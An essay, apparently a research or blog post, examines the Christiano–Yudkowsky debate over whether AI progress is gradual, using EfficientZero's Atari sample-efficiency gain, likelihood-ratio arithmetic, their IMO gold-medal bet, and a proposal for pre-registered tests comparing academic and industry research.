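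EfficientZero's fourfold gain was large but not extraordinary. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) found that the practice needed to reach a given score on Atari halved about every 10 to 18 months. At that rate, a fourfold gain would take 20 to 36 months, and a year would bring a gain of 1.6 to 2.3 times. EfficientZero's gain was therefore roughly twice what the trend predicted for a year.

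Christiano made a similar estimate from memory, guessing that the field had improved fourfold one year, twofold the next, and now fourfold again. He suspected that EfficientZero's gain was larger than Gwern's figure, which could make it surprising. But he pointed out that SPR, not MuZero, had held the record for learning from so little practice, and that SPR came from what he called a much smaller academic group. Combining SPR's better predictions with MuZero's planning would clearly have helped, but few academics had been willing to do the difficult work of reimplementing MuZero.

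He explained that his view was about what usually happens. A giant jump would surprise him if many people were working on a problem and making slow progress, and many people usually work on problems that are worth a lot of money. He didn't give jumps a probability of zero, so an opponent could not gain much by citing isolated events to which he would have given, say, 10%. The opponent would also have to give such events a higher probability, and would then be more wrong about the other 90% of cases, in which nothing dramatic happens. He thought the chance of a jump like EfficientZero was above 10%, unless DeepMind had already made a serious attempt and failed.

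To put his argument into numbers, suppose Christiano puts the chance of a jump in some field at 10% each year and a rival puts it at 30% (the rival's figure is invented). A jump favours the rival by 3 to 1, and a year without one favours Christiano by 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.3 to 1. The table shows how they would compare after ten years.

| Jumps in ten years | Who the record favours |
|---|---|
| 0 | Christiano, by 12 to 1 |
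| 1 | Christiano, by 3.2 to 1 |
| 2 | The rival, by 1.2 to 1 |
| 3 | The rival, by 4.6 to 1 |

The year of the jump, taken alone, favours the rival 3 to 1. But if that was the only jump in ten years, the full record favours Christiano by about 3 to 1.

Yudkowsky complained that Christiano's view could explain away any result. A modest jump from EfficientZero would have fit steady progress, and Christiano could explain the large one by saying that too few people had been working on the problem. Yudkowsky thought that a general view must "defy or excuse" such a result, meaning either deny that it happened as reported or admit that it needs a special explanation. He said that whenever he looked for a future event to test the view, he was told that the present was too unlike the conditions Christiano had in mind. He also argued that if EfficientZero didn't count because little money was at stake,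 smooth progress on many other unprofitable benchmarks shouldn't count in Christiano's favour.

This last point is a good one, and Christiano's answer was weak. He said that most things people work on a lot improve gradually, but this rests on the same kind of evidence Yudkowsky wanted him to discard. He did better when he offered to make predictions in advance on almost any question about AI and named results that would trouble him. One was a large commercial success from a clever idea in an uncrowded field. He said he would be really surprised, instead of 10% surprised, if EfficientZero turned out to be crucial for making robots work.

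Christiano's use of probabilities is the better way to treat a single event, but Yudkowsky was right that the probabilities are of little use if Christiano can choose which ones apply after the event. Suppose Christiano gives jumps a 20% chance in uncrowded fields and a 2% chance in crowded ones. If he decides that a field was uncrowded only after seeing a jump there, he can always say the jump had a 20% chance. To prevent this, he would have to classify the fields beforehand.

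Someone who defends universities can attribute every company win to hardware, and someone who defends companies can say of every academic win that no company was trying. Both excuses are sometimes true. Christiano thought it about 50% likely that DeepMind had little interest in two-hour Atari. Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind but was speaking for himself, suggested that the change might harm performance in board games and that the company wanted one method for everything. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, asked why DeepMind had put so much work into Atari if it didn't care about the results. Outsiders couldn't check any of these explanations, because DeepMind had published no record of what it had tried.

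### A bet with odds set in advance

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually agreed to test their views on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) puts the probability at 8% for Christiano and 16% for Yudkowsky. A gold medal would therefore favour Yudkowsky's view by 2 to 1, and no gold medal would favour Christiano's by about 1.1 to 1 (0.92 ÷ 0.84).

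In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached gold-medal level, though only Google had officially entered, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won. After more than three years, the bet had produced a likelihood ratio of 2. It would take three or four such wins in a row to reach a ratio of 10. Christiano had written from the start that a larger set of bets would be better.

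He had also warned that the result would show little about whether progress is steady in crowded fields, because few people had worked on theorem proving and there was no trend to extend. The two had looked for a question closer to their real disagreement but found none. A commenter added that the bet mostly compared a few hours' thought by each man, so a factor of 2 was too much to credit to their wider theories.

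A test that everyone has agreed on can also turn out to be uninformative. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) rates the year's problems on a difficulty scale used by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The five problems that the AI systems solved were rated 5 to 25, and the one they failed was rated 50. Google had already announced in May that one of its models had solved a problem rated 30, and its AlphaProof system had solved one rated 40 in 2024. A slightly improved system and a much better one would probably both have solved exactly five, so the score was of little use for distinguishing them. The medals are still evidence of reliability, because the systems produced five complete proofs when allowed only one submission.

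### Tests that would carry weight

A useful test of academic and industry research would start with a list of problems that an independent body fixed in advance. For each problem, the list would state how to measure success and whether any company expected to profit from a solution. It should include problems that companies did not choose, some with little commercial value and some that need little compute. The problems should vary in difficulty so the results don't bunch together as they did at the Olympiad. Anyone who believes a problem favours one side would have to say so before the results came in.

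Each group would then record how many people worked on the project and how much of their time they spent on it, how many GPU-hours it used, including those for failed experiments, and when it began. These records would let us calculate efficiency for each input separately, instead of choosing between head count and hardware after seeing who won. An outside body could hold the figures until the results were public, as with the dates on which companies finish training.

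A comparison should count misses by both universities and companies. It would have to include every group that tried and failed, as well as those that came second. It should also note when a company with the means to solve a problem never tried, since that reflects how companies choose their research. Known cases include universities missing the transformer and Google missing diffusion models.

If academia is half as efficient as industry and industry has ten times the input, it would take about 170 problems on average to reach a likelihood ratio of 10, because industry would usually win even if the two were equally efficient. If the inputs are equal, about 40 would be enough. The most informative problems are therefore those on which universities and companies spend similar amounts.

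CASP already meets part of this standard because its organisers publish poor results as well as winning ones. They could meet the rest by requiring each entrant to report how many people and GPU-hours its predictions took.
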